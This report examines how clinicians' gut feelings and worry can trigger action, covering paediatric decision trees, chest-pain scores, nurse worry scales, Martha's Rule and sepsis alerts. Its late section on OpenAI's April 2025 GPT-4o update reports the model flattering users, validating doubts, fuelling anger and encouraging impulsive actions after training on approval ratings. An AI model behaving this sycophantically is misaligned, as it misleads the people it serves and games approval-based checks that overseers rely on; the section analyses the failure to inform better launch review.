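An alarm can also be one item in a rule that does not depend on it entirely. The best-known example is a decision tree for acutely ill children, which Flemish researchers built from the 2004 data. It has four questions:

1. Does the doctor have a gut feeling that something is wrong?
2. Is the child short of breath?
3. Is the child's temperature above 39.95 °C?
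4. Does the child have diarrhoea and an age between 1 and 2.5 years?

The doctor stops at the first "yes" and counts the child as positive, so a child is negative only if all four answers are "no".

This compensates for the alarm's main weakness, which is that doctors often feel no alarm about a child who is ill. The 2004 data included 3,981 children, some of them from emergency departments, and 31 had a serious infection. Gut feeling identified 20 of the 31, and the other questions found ten more, but 454 children without a serious infection also tested positive. When the researchers built a decision tree without gut feeling, the first question became whether a parent said this illness was different.

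In the tree, a doctor's alarm is enough to make a child positive. A doctor who feels reassured still has to take the temperature, and a reading of 40.5 °C counts whatever the doctor feels.

*Validating a decision tree for serious infection* (Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 276 doctors applied the tree to a new group of Flemish children in 2013 and 2014. In general practice, the tree identified every child who was admitted to hospital with a serious infection (100% sensitivity). Its specificity was 77.7%, and 23% of the children tested positive.

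However, there were only 11 of these seriously ill children. The researchers had planned for 59 cases in 6,500 children, but serious infections were rarer in general practice than they expected. The tree identified all 11, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity goes down to 71.5%, so it could be missing more than a quarter of seriously ill children. Eight of the 11 had pneumonia, two had a urinary infection and one had appendicitis. None had sepsis or meningitis, which GPs probably fear most. Most of the children with those two diseases were in emergency departments, where the tree identified only 70% of them.

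Verbakel and colleagues' claim that the tree is suitable for ruling out serious infection in general practice is premature, given the small numbers. Their better argument is that doctors initially missed four of the 11 ill children, all of whom were positive on the tree.

A positive result means much less. Of 1,000 children in general practice, about three would have a serious infection and test positive, and about 222 would test positive without one. The PPV is about 1.3%. Raising the temperature limit from 39.95 °C to 40 °C reduces the false positives to about 164 and increases the PPV to 1.8%. This small change probably has such a large effect because many parents and doctors record exactly 40. Even with the higher limit, a GP who referred every positive child would send more than 50 to hospital for each one with a serious infection.

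*How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections* reports an earlier test of the tree on existing records. The tree's sensitivity was over 90% where serious infections were rare. But Verbakel and colleagues note that the records contained no direct measure of gut feeling, so the researchers had to approximate it from other information. The test is therefore weak evidence about the value of a real alarm.

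Rules that leave out a doctor's judgement do not necessarily do better. *Clinical prediction models for serious infections in children* (Bos, De Burghgraeve and colleagues, 2023) applied four other tools to the children from 2013 and 2014, including those seen in hospital. One, the Pediatric Advanced Warning Score, uses breathing, pulse and similar measurements, and it identified only 32% of the serious infections. The comparison is a little unfair, because the score was meant for children in emergency departments who might need intensive care. Two more elaborate models, which predict the risk of specific infections, did considerably better, but one requires a blood test and the other has 26 items.

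### A drop of blood before a referral

A blood test could identify the many children who test positive on the tree but are not seriously ill. The most promising candidate is C-reactive protein (CRP), whose level in the blood rises with inflammation. *Optimizing antibiotic prescribing for acutely ill children in primary care* describes a device that needs only a small drop of blood, which makes it practical for children. The GP can have the result before the family goes home.

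Flemish researchers combined the test with the tree in several ways. In the study plan *Diagnosing serious infections in acutely ill children in ambulatory care*, every child who is positive on the tree gets a CRP test, and children who are negative are randomly assigned to the test or usual care. Testing some of the negative children reduces verification bias.

In the trial *Should all acutely ill children in primary care be tested*, researchers randomly assigned 78 Flemish practices to test either every acutely ill child or only some of them. In the second group, GPs tested a child only if they were concerned or if the child was breathless, had a temperature of at least 40 °C, or was 12 to 30 months old and had diarrhoea. This is the right comparison for judging whether an alarm is a useful trigger. If testing every child found no more serious infections, the GP's concern and the three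 other criteria would have spared most children a test without harming anyone.

A later Belgian trial, ARON, used a similar sequence with 6,750 children. *Behavioural impact of antibiotic stewardship in children in primary care* describes how GPs decided on clinical grounds whether to test a child's CRP level and gave the parents a booklet of safety-netting advice. If the level was 5 mg per litre or more, the GP could consider a referral or further tests. The trial mainly aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions safely, so it did not directly test how well GPs find serious infections.

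In these designs, the alarm leads to a CRP blood test, and only a child with a raised level needs further assessment. But CRP takes hours to rise, so a low level early in an illness does not prove that the alarm was false. The GP should still tell the parents when to come back.

### Points in a chest pain score

Doctors in emergency departments often use the HEART score to judge whether chest pain comes from the heart. A patient gets 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five elements: the history of the pain, the electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. GPs usually cannot measure troponin on the spot, so *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* (Harskamp, Kleton and colleagues, 2021) tested replacing it with the GP's sense of alarm.

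The researchers used the records of 664 patients with chest pain who had gone to an out-of-hours GP service in the Dutch town of Alkmaar in 2017. Within six weeks, 32 of them (4.8%) had died, had a heart attack or unstable angina, or needed a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The researchers calculated how many patients GPs would have referred urgently at different cutoff scores, and how many of these 32 they would have missed. They also calculated a version of the score with only the other four elements.

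| Basis for an urgent referral | Patients referred | Missed, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPs' own judgement | 157 | 6 |
| Score with alarm, 3 points or more | 293 | 1 |
| Score with alarm, 4 points or more | 186 | 3 |
| Score with alarm, 5 points or more | 110 | 9 |
| Score without alarm, 2 points or more | 332 | 1 |
| Score without alarm, 3 points or more | 224 | 5 |
| Score without alarm, 4 points or more | 137 | 9 |

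Including alarm seems to help. With a threshold of 3 points, GPs would have missed one patient and referred 293, whereas without alarm they would have had to refer 332 to miss only one. The most attractive threshold is probably 4 points, at which GPs would have referred 29 more patients than they did and missed three fewer, though both differences could be due to chance. Harskamp and colleagues give the p-value for the extra referrals as 0.18 in one place and 0.08 in another, neither of which is statistically significant.

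The bigger problem is that nobody had asked the GPs whether they felt alarm. Harskamp and colleagues inferred it from what the GPs did. Patients got 2 points if the GP sent them to hospital immediately or called an ambulance, and 1 point if the GP arranged a non-urgent referral or phoned a specialist. They got no points if the GP told them to see their own doctor or gave no advice about follow-up.

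The "alarm" in this study is therefore the GP's own decision to refer urgently. All 157 patients whom GPs referred urgently started with 2 points, and they included 26 of the 32 ill patients, so adding the decision naturally improved the score. A GP may also have called an ambulance because of an abnormal electrocardiogram, in which case the same finding earned points twice. And since Harskamp and colleagues treated any symptom missing from the notes as absent, a worried GP who wrote fuller notes could have raised the history points too.

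Unlike the decision tree, the points score can also lead a GP to ignore a strong alarm when there is no other evidence. Suppose a 40-year-old man has chest pain that sounds harmless, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors, but his GP feels strongly that something is wrong. He gets 2 points for the alarm and none for anything else, which is too few for a referral at any of the three thresholds. A 70-year-old who has had a heart attack gets 4 points for age and history of heart disease alone, even if the GP feels no alarm. This could be fixed by making a strong alarm a reason for some check, such as a second electrocardiogram or a call to a cardiologist, whatever the total.

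GPs may not need the score. Harskamp and colleagues had earlier surveyed about 300 GPs, most of whom would accept missing 0.5% to 2.5% of cases and making up to 50 unnecessary referrals for each patient with a heart attack or unstable angina. In Alkmaar, unaided GPs missed 6 of 664 patients (0.9%) and made about five unnecessary referrals for each ill patient they found, both within the ranges their colleagues would accept. Fifty unnecessary referrals for each ill patient corresponds to a PPV of about 2%, somewhat below NICE's 3% for cancer.

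Harskamp and colleagues call for further validation. A proper test would have GPs record how alarmed they are before they see the electrocardiogram or decide what to do. Until someone runs such a test, the study is better evidence for GPs' decisions than for their feelings.

### Feelings that lead nowhere

Doctors act on their alarms even without a rule for how to respond, and they may respond badly. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* covers 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections, assessed by 518 clinicians at 244 English practices. Clinicians who felt something was wrong were more likely to refer the child and also more likely to prescribe antibiotics. After adjustment for other factors, a gut feeling was not associated with the child coming back sicker. The antibiotics may have prevented some of these return visits, but they are a poor response to an unexplained feeling,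 because they treat a disease that nobody has found and don't help the doctor learn whether the alarm was right.

Official guidance is often too vague to prevent this. The NICE guideline on suspected cancer tells GPs to trust their own intuition and their patients', but the 2020 review found no advice in it on how to do so. A GP who reads it will not know whether an uneasy feeling calls for a blood test, a call to a specialist or another appointment in two weeks. Van den Bruel and colleagues' three steps are more useful because a GP can carry them out and a colleague can later check whether the GP did.

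Some GPs keep the feeling to themselves. The review covers interviews by Johansen and colleagues with 11 Norwegian GPs, some of whom left gut feelings out of their referral decisions because these were "nothing big". One Oxfordshire GP, qualified for two years, said she would never write in a referral letter that she had a gut feeling. Others tried to make the patient fit the official criteria, sometimes by ordering extra tests. These tests may be useful, but they take time, and the specialist who reads the letter never learns what originally worried the GP.

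In a report that the 2020 review discusses, NHS England and the charities Cancer Research UK and Macmillan Cancer Support suggested a more formal version of this, in which GPs would use risk-prediction tools to "legitimise" urgent referrals based on gut feelings. A tool can do this only if the feeling comes from a symptom or risk factor that the tool includes. A GP who is worried because a talkative patient has gone quiet would get a low score, which would make the referral harder to defend than before.

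GPs have reason to be careful about what they write, because hospitals do reject their referrals. Some of the Norwegian GPs had referred patients on a gut feeling, but specialists rejected them for lack of clinical evidence. These patients later turned out to have cancer. Such stories show that rejection can be harmful, but not how often it is.

Hospitals commonly reject suspected-cancer referrals, whatever the reason for the referral. Hiscock, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden systems in primary care cancer detection*, interviewed 20 GPs in Wales between 2016 and 2019. Hospitals had returned referrals to most of them as inappropriate. The GPs described anger, frustration and self-doubt, and many felt that specialists did not trust them. They wanted their patients to be seen but were afraid of standing out for referring too many. One said part of them wanted to refer everyone at a 3%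 risk, but "you don't want to completely swamp the system".

A GP whose referrals keep coming back will probably wait for firmer evidence next time and may stop recording weaker alarms. The hospital would then see fewer unnecessary referrals and conclude that its strictness was working, while more patients with early cancer went home without being investigated. Guidelines could add to the effect by offering GPs a protection that a gut feeling doesn't. Another Welsh GP found them comforting because, if a decision turned out to be wrong, it would at least have been based on something.

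Specialists need some way to refuse referrals, or GPs could fill clinics with patients who have little chance of being ill. But if specialists can ignore a GP's gut feeling, it won't reliably lead to an investigation. A referral form could include a box for gut feeling and a line for what the GP noticed. A hospital that declined to see the patient could then be required to phone the GP and agree on an alternative, such as a scan or a second visit within two weeks. Some Oxfordshire GPs already phoned the specialist before referring, and the specialist often agreed to see the patient or suggested a better route. However, most accounts of this working came from experienced GPs, and a newly qualified GP may need a written rule to get the same response.

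## Letting worried ward staff and families call for help

A newly qualified GP with an unexplained worry depends on the goodwill of the specialist who picks up the phone, but nurses in many hospitals can rely on a written rule. They may call an emergency team to the bedside if a patient on an ordinary ward meets any criterion on a set list, which often includes the nurse's own worry.

The teams that answer these calls are known as rapid response teams or medical emergency teams. According to *Rapid response systems*, Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first medical emergency team in 1989. Nurses had traditionally noticed patients who were "going off" (deteriorating), but they had neither the training nor the authority to act. They often relied on junior doctors who knew little about resuscitation, and problems moved up the ranks one level at a time. A formal consultation with another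 specialist could take hours or days.

### Worry on the poster

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that displayed its list of reasons to call the medical emergency team on a large red poster in every ward. The list included "Staff member is worried about the patient" along with signs such as a very slow or very fast pulse. Nurses, physiotherapists, social workers, speech therapists and doctors of any rank could all call the team, which consisted of a doctor and a nurse from intensive care and a doctor from the medical wards. Previously, the hospital had a traditional emergency team for cardiac arrests.

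*Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team* gives a similar list from a teaching hospital. Staff could call if the pulse suddenly fell below 40 or rose above 130 beats a minute, if the patient took fewer than 8 or more than 30 breaths a minute, or if systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) dropped below 90. Low oxygen despite treatment, very little urine and a change in consciousness were also reasons to call. The hospital added worry to the list so that staff could get senior help in any possible emergency.

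Other hospitals set different thresholds. *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service* describes a service whose thresholds were a pulse of 140 and a breathing rate of 36. A patient with a pulse of 135 and a breathing rate of 32 would meet both the pulse and breathing criteria at the teaching hospital, but neither in this service. A nurse who thinks such a patient looks dreadful can still call the team by giving worry as the reason, so the worry criterion partly makes up for thresholds that are set too high.

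Worry accounts for a small share of calls. Between March 2012 and December 2014, the same service recorded the first call for each of 7,936 patients. "Serious concern" was the only reason in 299 cases (3.8%), while low blood pressure was the only reason in 2,459 (31%). Another 909 patients met more than one criterion. *The Epidemiology of Emergency Calls in a Tertiary Emergency Department*, a 2025 study, reports that serious concern triggered 41 of 600 calls (6.8%) for admitted patients who were still in the emergency department.

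These shares probably understate how often a call begins with worry. A nurse who feels uneasy usually measures the patient's pulse and blood pressure and, if either is abnormal, gives that as the reason for the call. The calls recorded under "serious concern" are therefore those for which the nurse had no more specific reason, as with the GPs' sense of alarm.

Some hospitals give staff worry the same weight as an abnormal vital sign. *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* describes one where each abnormal vital sign scores a point, staff concern also scores a point, and a single point is enough to call the team. Worry alone can therefore trigger a review. The nurse only has to decide that a team with more expertise needs to come and look, not that the patient needs intensive care.

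### Putting a number on worry

The criterion is easy to use but vague. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 articles because hospitals often include nurses' worry in their warning systems without making clear what counts as worry. To check whether its nurses' worry is accurate, a hospital needs to record it in a more uniform way, and researchers have tried two main approaches.

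One approach is to list what worries nurses. A 2015 review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found 37 signs and symptoms and grouped them under 10 headings. Nurses often described worry before the vital signs had changed, which is the main argument for using it. But all the evidence came from researchers who started with patients who had deteriorated and looked back for signs of worry, so they could not count the patients who had worried a nurse and then got better. The review called for studies in which nurses record their worry as they go.

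The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS) turns such a list into a form. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on a different scale for nurses' intuition, lists the nine DENWIS indicators: breathing, circulation, rigors (violent shivering), mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of the illness, the patient's own feeling and the nurse's subjective observations.

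The last few indicators on the form are the clearest additions to vital signs. The commentary gives the example of a patient having a heart attack whose National Early Warning Score, the British total of points for abnormal vital signs, stays below 5 although other symptoms call for emergency care. Pain, agitation or the patient's own sense of getting worse could alert a nurse to such a case. The indicators for breathing, circulation and mental state overlap with the ordinary score. Most of DENWIS records specific reasons for worry, such as agitation, and only the entry for subjective observations leaves obvious room for a feeling without a specific reason.

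The other approach is to ask nurses how worried they are. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, did this on two medical and two surgical units in the United States. At the start of each shift, nurses scored each patient on a five-point scale, the Worry Factor, and they updated the score whenever they noticed a change. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) from 3,185 patients. Three reviewers assessed the cases, and the researchers tracked transfers to intensive care. The researchers concluded that nurses' worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours.

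Like the better GP studies, this one had clinicians record their worry for every patient before the outcome. However, a nurse's worry can lead to a transfer to intensive care, for example by persuading a doctor to look again, so the worry may have caused some of the transfers it correctly predicted.

There were 169 outcome events, or about one for every 184 patient-shifts. If each event followed a single shift, a level of worry that multiplied the odds of deterioration by ten would still be followed by deterioration only about 5% of the time. Nineteen false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable for a team visit. A phone call to the ward's own doctor would be a more sensible response to a moderate score. A graded scale lets a hospital match its response to the score in this way, which the poster's single criterion does not.

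### Worry that nurses leave in the chart

Nurses already record some of their worry without filling in a special form. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that nurses write comments throughout the electronic record, but colleagues rarely read them. On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records have nothing as noticeable.

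CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses, is a computer model meant to replace the red circle. It searches nurses' records for signs that they are watching a patient more closely than usual. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, these signs include how often and when nurses assess the patient, and the model produces a new risk score every hour. Doctors and nurses see the patient marked green, yellow or red.

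Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested whether patients do better when their doctors and nurses see the score in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. A cluster-randomized trial randomly assigns groups of patients instead of individuals, which makes sense when the same staff look after many patients and share a screen. Across 60,893 hospital stays in two American health systems, patients in the CONCERN group had a 35.6% lower instantaneous risk of dying in hospital, according to Liu, who summarized the trial for JournalFeed. The American Medical Informatics Association reports that their average stay was more than half a day shorter and their risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

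The instantaneous risk is the chance of dying at a given moment among patients who are still in hospital. A 35.6% reduction in it does not mean exactly 35.6% fewer deaths, and it leaves out deaths after discharge. The reduction is still very large for a coloured marker on a screen, and it would be good to see another trial repeat it. The sepsis result deserves less weight because sepsis was not one of the five outcomes that the researchers hoped to improve. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists these as deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions.

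This is the best evidence that acting on clinicians' concern can help patients, because the groups that got the system were chosen at random. But CONCERN infers nurses' worry from what they do, without asking them, just as the Alkmaar researchers inferred GPs' alarm from their referrals. This is less of a problem here, because the trial measured whether patients survived and didn't need to establish that the nurses had felt anything.

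The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' judgement. A display that flagged the same number of patients based on their vital signs might have worked too, and only a trial comparing the two could settle that. According to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomized trials, the effect of such systems may depend on the whole chain from measurement to treatment as well as on how accurately they detect deterioration.

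*How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025), from the University of Colorado, reports that the CONCERN system can detect deterioration up to 42 hours earlier. That is the best case, and a typical patient may gain much less. CONCERN also depends on nurses charting as they do now. If a hospital required extra entries for every patient, or cut paperwork so that nurses wrote down less, the same charting pattern would no longer mean the same thing, and someone would have to check the model again.

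### Martha's Rule

A patient's family may notice a change before any nurse does, because they know how the patient normally behaves. Martha Mills was 13 when she died in London in 2021. She had injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and developed sepsis in hospital. Her family repeatedly told staff that they were worried, but staff did not respond adequately. In 2022 a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents began a public campaign in September 2023. According to Mondaq's *What Is Martha's Rule, And How Can It Protect Your Rights?*, the government promised a rule in her name within weeks, and NHS England, which runs the public health service, announced the programme in February 2024.

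The rule has three parts, which NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) sets out:

- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answer in a structured way.
- Any member of staff can ask a different team to review a patient who seems to be deteriorating, if the ward is not responding to the concern.
- Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review.

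Unlike the worry entry on the red poster, a call under Martha's Rule is a last resort for people who have already raised a concern and feel that nobody is acting on it. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the reviewer should be independent of the team responsible for the patient. A call guarantees a review but gives the caller no right to a particular test or treatment, and the reviewer decides what happens next.

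The table shows the calls from September 2024 to March 2026 and how many of them related to acute deterioration.

| Caller | Calls | Related to acute deterioration | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Calls from staff were twice as likely as calls from families to be right about deterioration. But families made five times as many calls, so they found more than twice as many deteriorating patients. If only staff had been allowed to call, 2,814 of these calls would have been made by staff instead or not made at all.

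Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration, 3,340 raised another clinical problem, such as a delayed test or a medication error or delay, and 3,360 were about poor communication. A family that phones because nobody has explained the treatment has still found a problem the hospital should fix, though it may not need an urgent review.

NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the total had risen to 19,177 calls by July 2026. Penningtons Manches Cooper reports that 5,660 of these calls related to acute deterioration, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care, and 2,683 led to another change in treatment. Roughly one call in six therefore changed the patient's care, and one in 26 led to a transfer.

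None of these figures has a comparison group. The headline of BBC News' *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* credits the rule with saving hundreds of lives, but hospitals count transfers and treatments, and nobody knows how many of the patients would have died without the rule. Some would have gone to intensive care a few hours later anyway. The "other changes in treatment" up to March 2026 also include 57 patients who moved to end-of-life care, which may have been the right decision but did not save their lives.

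A better test is still possible because NHS England plans to extend the rule to every emergency department in stages by March 2028. If it randomised the order in which hospitals join, researchers could compare deaths in departments that already had the rule with deaths in those still waiting for it.

### Patients whose scores looked fine

Hospitals in England also record whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review by itself. Of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026, 2,255 had a score from before the call, and in 1,816 of these (81%) the score was too low to trigger a review. This is the closest the official figures come to comparing patients identified only by someone's worry with patients whose vital signs were also abnormal.

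| Early warning score before the call | Calls | Advice only | Transfer of care | Other change in treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High enough to trigger a review | 439 | 79 (18%) | 90 (21%) | 270 (62%) |
| Too low | 1,816 | 568 (31%) | 254 (14%) | 994 (55%) |

Patients with low scores were less likely to need a transfer, so the score is informative. But there were so many more of them that they accounted for 254 of the 344 transfers. A hospital that reassured worried relatives by pointing to a normal score would have been wrong about many very ill patients.

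NHS England concludes that the rule finds patients who need treatment but whom a score would have missed. That seems right for individual patients, but the 81% overstates how often scores fail. Staff already review patients with high scores through the usual channels, so their families have less reason to phone the helpline. The figures also leave out patients with normal scores about whom nobody worried. NHS England advises caution and says that it does not publish the data to compare ways of raising the alarm.

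The daily question to patients may be the most underrated part of the rule. It prompted 448 of the 1,854 deterioration calls in which staff had asked it. Of those 448 calls, 80% led to a transfer or another change in treatment, compared with 71% of the others. The difference may have many causes. Asking everyone daily also reaches patients who would never phone a helpline.

### Which parents doctors believe

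Calls about a deteriorating child usually come from a parent or carer. Up to March 2026, families made 280 of the 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under, staff made 43 and patients made none. Before a parent resorts to the helpline, the response to their concern depends on whether the child's doctor takes it seriously.

Cuypers, Dessers and colleagues interviewed 15 GPs and 15 paediatricians in Flanders, in nine groups, about how they judge a worried parent (*Physicians’ appraisal of parental concerns*, 2025). The doctors agreed that parents become better judges with each child. One GP said that parents with older children consult less often, and usually for something more serious when they do. All the doctors were inclined to take parents who work in health care more seriously. They also gave more weight to an orderly, coherent account.

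How clearly a parent describes a child's illness is a poor sign of how ill the child is. A frightened first-time parent who speaks little of the local language may give a confused account of a child with meningitis. Some of the doctors said they order tests sooner when they can't understand the parent well, which is a reasonable precaution. Others knew they could err in the opposite direction by overestimating the medical knowledge of highly educated parents.

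The doctor's own circumstances mattered as well. One GP described evening consultations after four or five nights without sleep, when the examination is less precise and the doctor notices fewer signals. Another thought that trainees pick up a sense of alarm from their supervisors, becoming more easily alarmed under an anxious doctor and less easily under a dismissive one. GPs also said that fear of legal trouble led them to order tests or make referrals they did not think were medically urgent.

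Cuypers and colleagues list disease severity among the strongest influences, but only 6 of the 30 doctors mentioned it, compared with 29 who mentioned their own work experience and 26 who mentioned the parent's family. How often people mention something is a weak measure of its influence, and the doctors may have thought severity too obvious to mention. The interviews show what doctors think influences them, so learning what actually does would require observing consultations.

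One GP in the study had a simpler rule: "If parents are worried, be on your guard regardless of any other factor." That seems a good reason for a second look, but not for admitting every such child to hospital, because concern can be as common, and as weak a sign of serious infection, as it was among the parents in Riga. Phoning a helpline takes more determination than answering yes to a researcher, so a call under Martha's Rule may well be a stronger signal than concern alone.

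The rule gives people a way round a doctor who isn't convinced, but it probably helps confident parents most. Penningtons Manches Cooper cites an interim evaluation at three hospitals that adopted the rule early. Patients, families and staff there felt it helped them be heard, but the evaluation found that people who find it harder to speak up needed better access. Children up to 15 also make up a smaller share of deterioration calls than of hospital care overall.

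### Calls that nobody makes and calls that pile up

Staff made only 14% of the calls under Martha's Rule up to March 2026, although they are with patients all day. Many will have had other ways to get help, including the rapid response team. But a junior nurse may hesitate to ask a different team for a review, because it means telling colleagues that they are not responding. The 60% accuracy of staff calls fits this explanation, because people who call only when they are nearly certain will usually be right, but will not call for some patients who need help.

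Early warning scores can make nurses hesitate too. In *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, nurses at six Danish hospitals said the scores helped them recognize deteriorating patients and work with other professions. They also found the scores frustratingly inflexible and feared making mistakes when adjusting them. A nurse with these fears may feel safer following a normal score than calling about a patient who merely looks wrong.

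A cold reception can have the same effect. Emergency-team calls in the 2025 study lasted 41 minutes on average, and a nurse who has taken up that much of an intensive care doctor's time for nothing may wait longer before calling again, as a GP might after a hospital returns a referral. Hospitals could make this less likely by telling callers what the team found and thanking them when it found nothing. The interim evaluation of Martha's Rule listed communication about what happened after a call as an area for improvement.

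Doctors can fairly complain in return that the teams are busy. In the service with the higher thresholds, the daily average rose from 11.0 calls in 2012 to 14.5 in 2014. At 41 minutes each, that many calls would keep a team busy for about ten hours a day, and its doctors and nurses may be needed elsewhere. Martha's Rule adds little to this workload. Even in July 2026, its busiest month so far, hospitals received 1,678 calls, an average of fewer than eight for each of the 221 sites.

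Calls based on worry alone also add little work. If they made up 3.8% of all calls, as they did of first calls, the service received about one every two days, and doubling them would add one more every two days. Low blood pressure alone prompted eight times as many first calls as worry did, so a hospital that wanted to reduce its emergency team's workload would do better to reconsider the blood-pressure threshold than to remove worry from the calling criteria.

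## Acting on unease about an AI system

A hospital can list worry among its reasons to call an emergency team. OpenAI had no such rule in April 2025, when some of its testers felt uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, an AI model behind ChatGPT.

### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked new versions of its model before release. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of problems in maths, coding and conversation. It ran safety tests, mostly for what malicious users could do with the model. It ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and habits. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to each version to get a feel for it, which the company informally called a "vibe check".

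The April update combined several changes. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the fault that later became obvious, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

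A few testers' impressions of an OpenAI update were close to a GP's sense of alarm. The company had to choose between those impressions and good measurements, and it launched the update because users had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

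OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software blogger, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. With hindsight it is hard to disagree, but people remember this alarm because it was right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine.

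A better reason to take the testers seriously was that the A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it is sycophantic. Of all the checks, the testers' was probably the most likely to catch the problem, because they judged the model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

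### A promise to block launches

OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks.

OpenAI's promise makes unease a reason to block a launch, but it doesn't set out any step that must follow when a tester feels uneasy. OpenAI does not specify how many testers have to feel uneasy, who decides whether to block, or what would lift the block. In the same passage, it describes weighing qualitative and quantitative signals, so it could consider a tester's unease, launch anyway and still keep its promise. A nurse who reads "staff member is worried" on the red poster knows whom to phone, but an uneasy OpenAI tester knows only that the feeling might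 count toward a decision to block.

Two of the other changes could serve as the missing step. OpenAI planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before release. If a tester's unease had automatically led to an alpha phase in April, the volunteers might have noticed the flattery, but they might also have enjoyed it, as the users in the A/B test seem to have.

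### Nurses who distrust an alert

Many American hospitals use algorithms that warn of sepsis, so nurses have more everyday experience of doubting software than most people. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, describes an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

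Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, she believed she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test was negative. Her hospital, UC Davis Medical Center, replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that it disciplines nurses for an override only when it is blatantly against standards of care. If the hospital is right about its rules, Beebe did not know them, which would have much the same effect at the bedside as a strict rule.

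Both nurses could say what was wrong with the alert, so neither was acting on a gut feeling in the strict sense. Beebe also described gut feelings to Scientific American, saying that she often doesn't feel right about a patient, perhaps only because of how the skin looks or feels.

The two overrides also differ in what they would have stopped, which matters more than whether the nurse could give a reason. Hart wanted to stop a treatment that might have killed the patient, while Beebe wanted to skip a test. A GP's alarm adds a check, but a nurse who dismisses an alert removes one, so doubting the software has the same effect as feeling reassured about the patient. A blood draw could expose Beebe's patient to infection and cost him money, but that burden was small compared with undetected sepsis.

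Dismissing alerts may delay treatment. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a study of an alert system called TREWS. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than when staff dismissed the alert, confirmed it late or never dealt with it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a doctor who confirms an alert quickly may already have suspected sepsis, and would then have ordered antibiotics quickly without the software.

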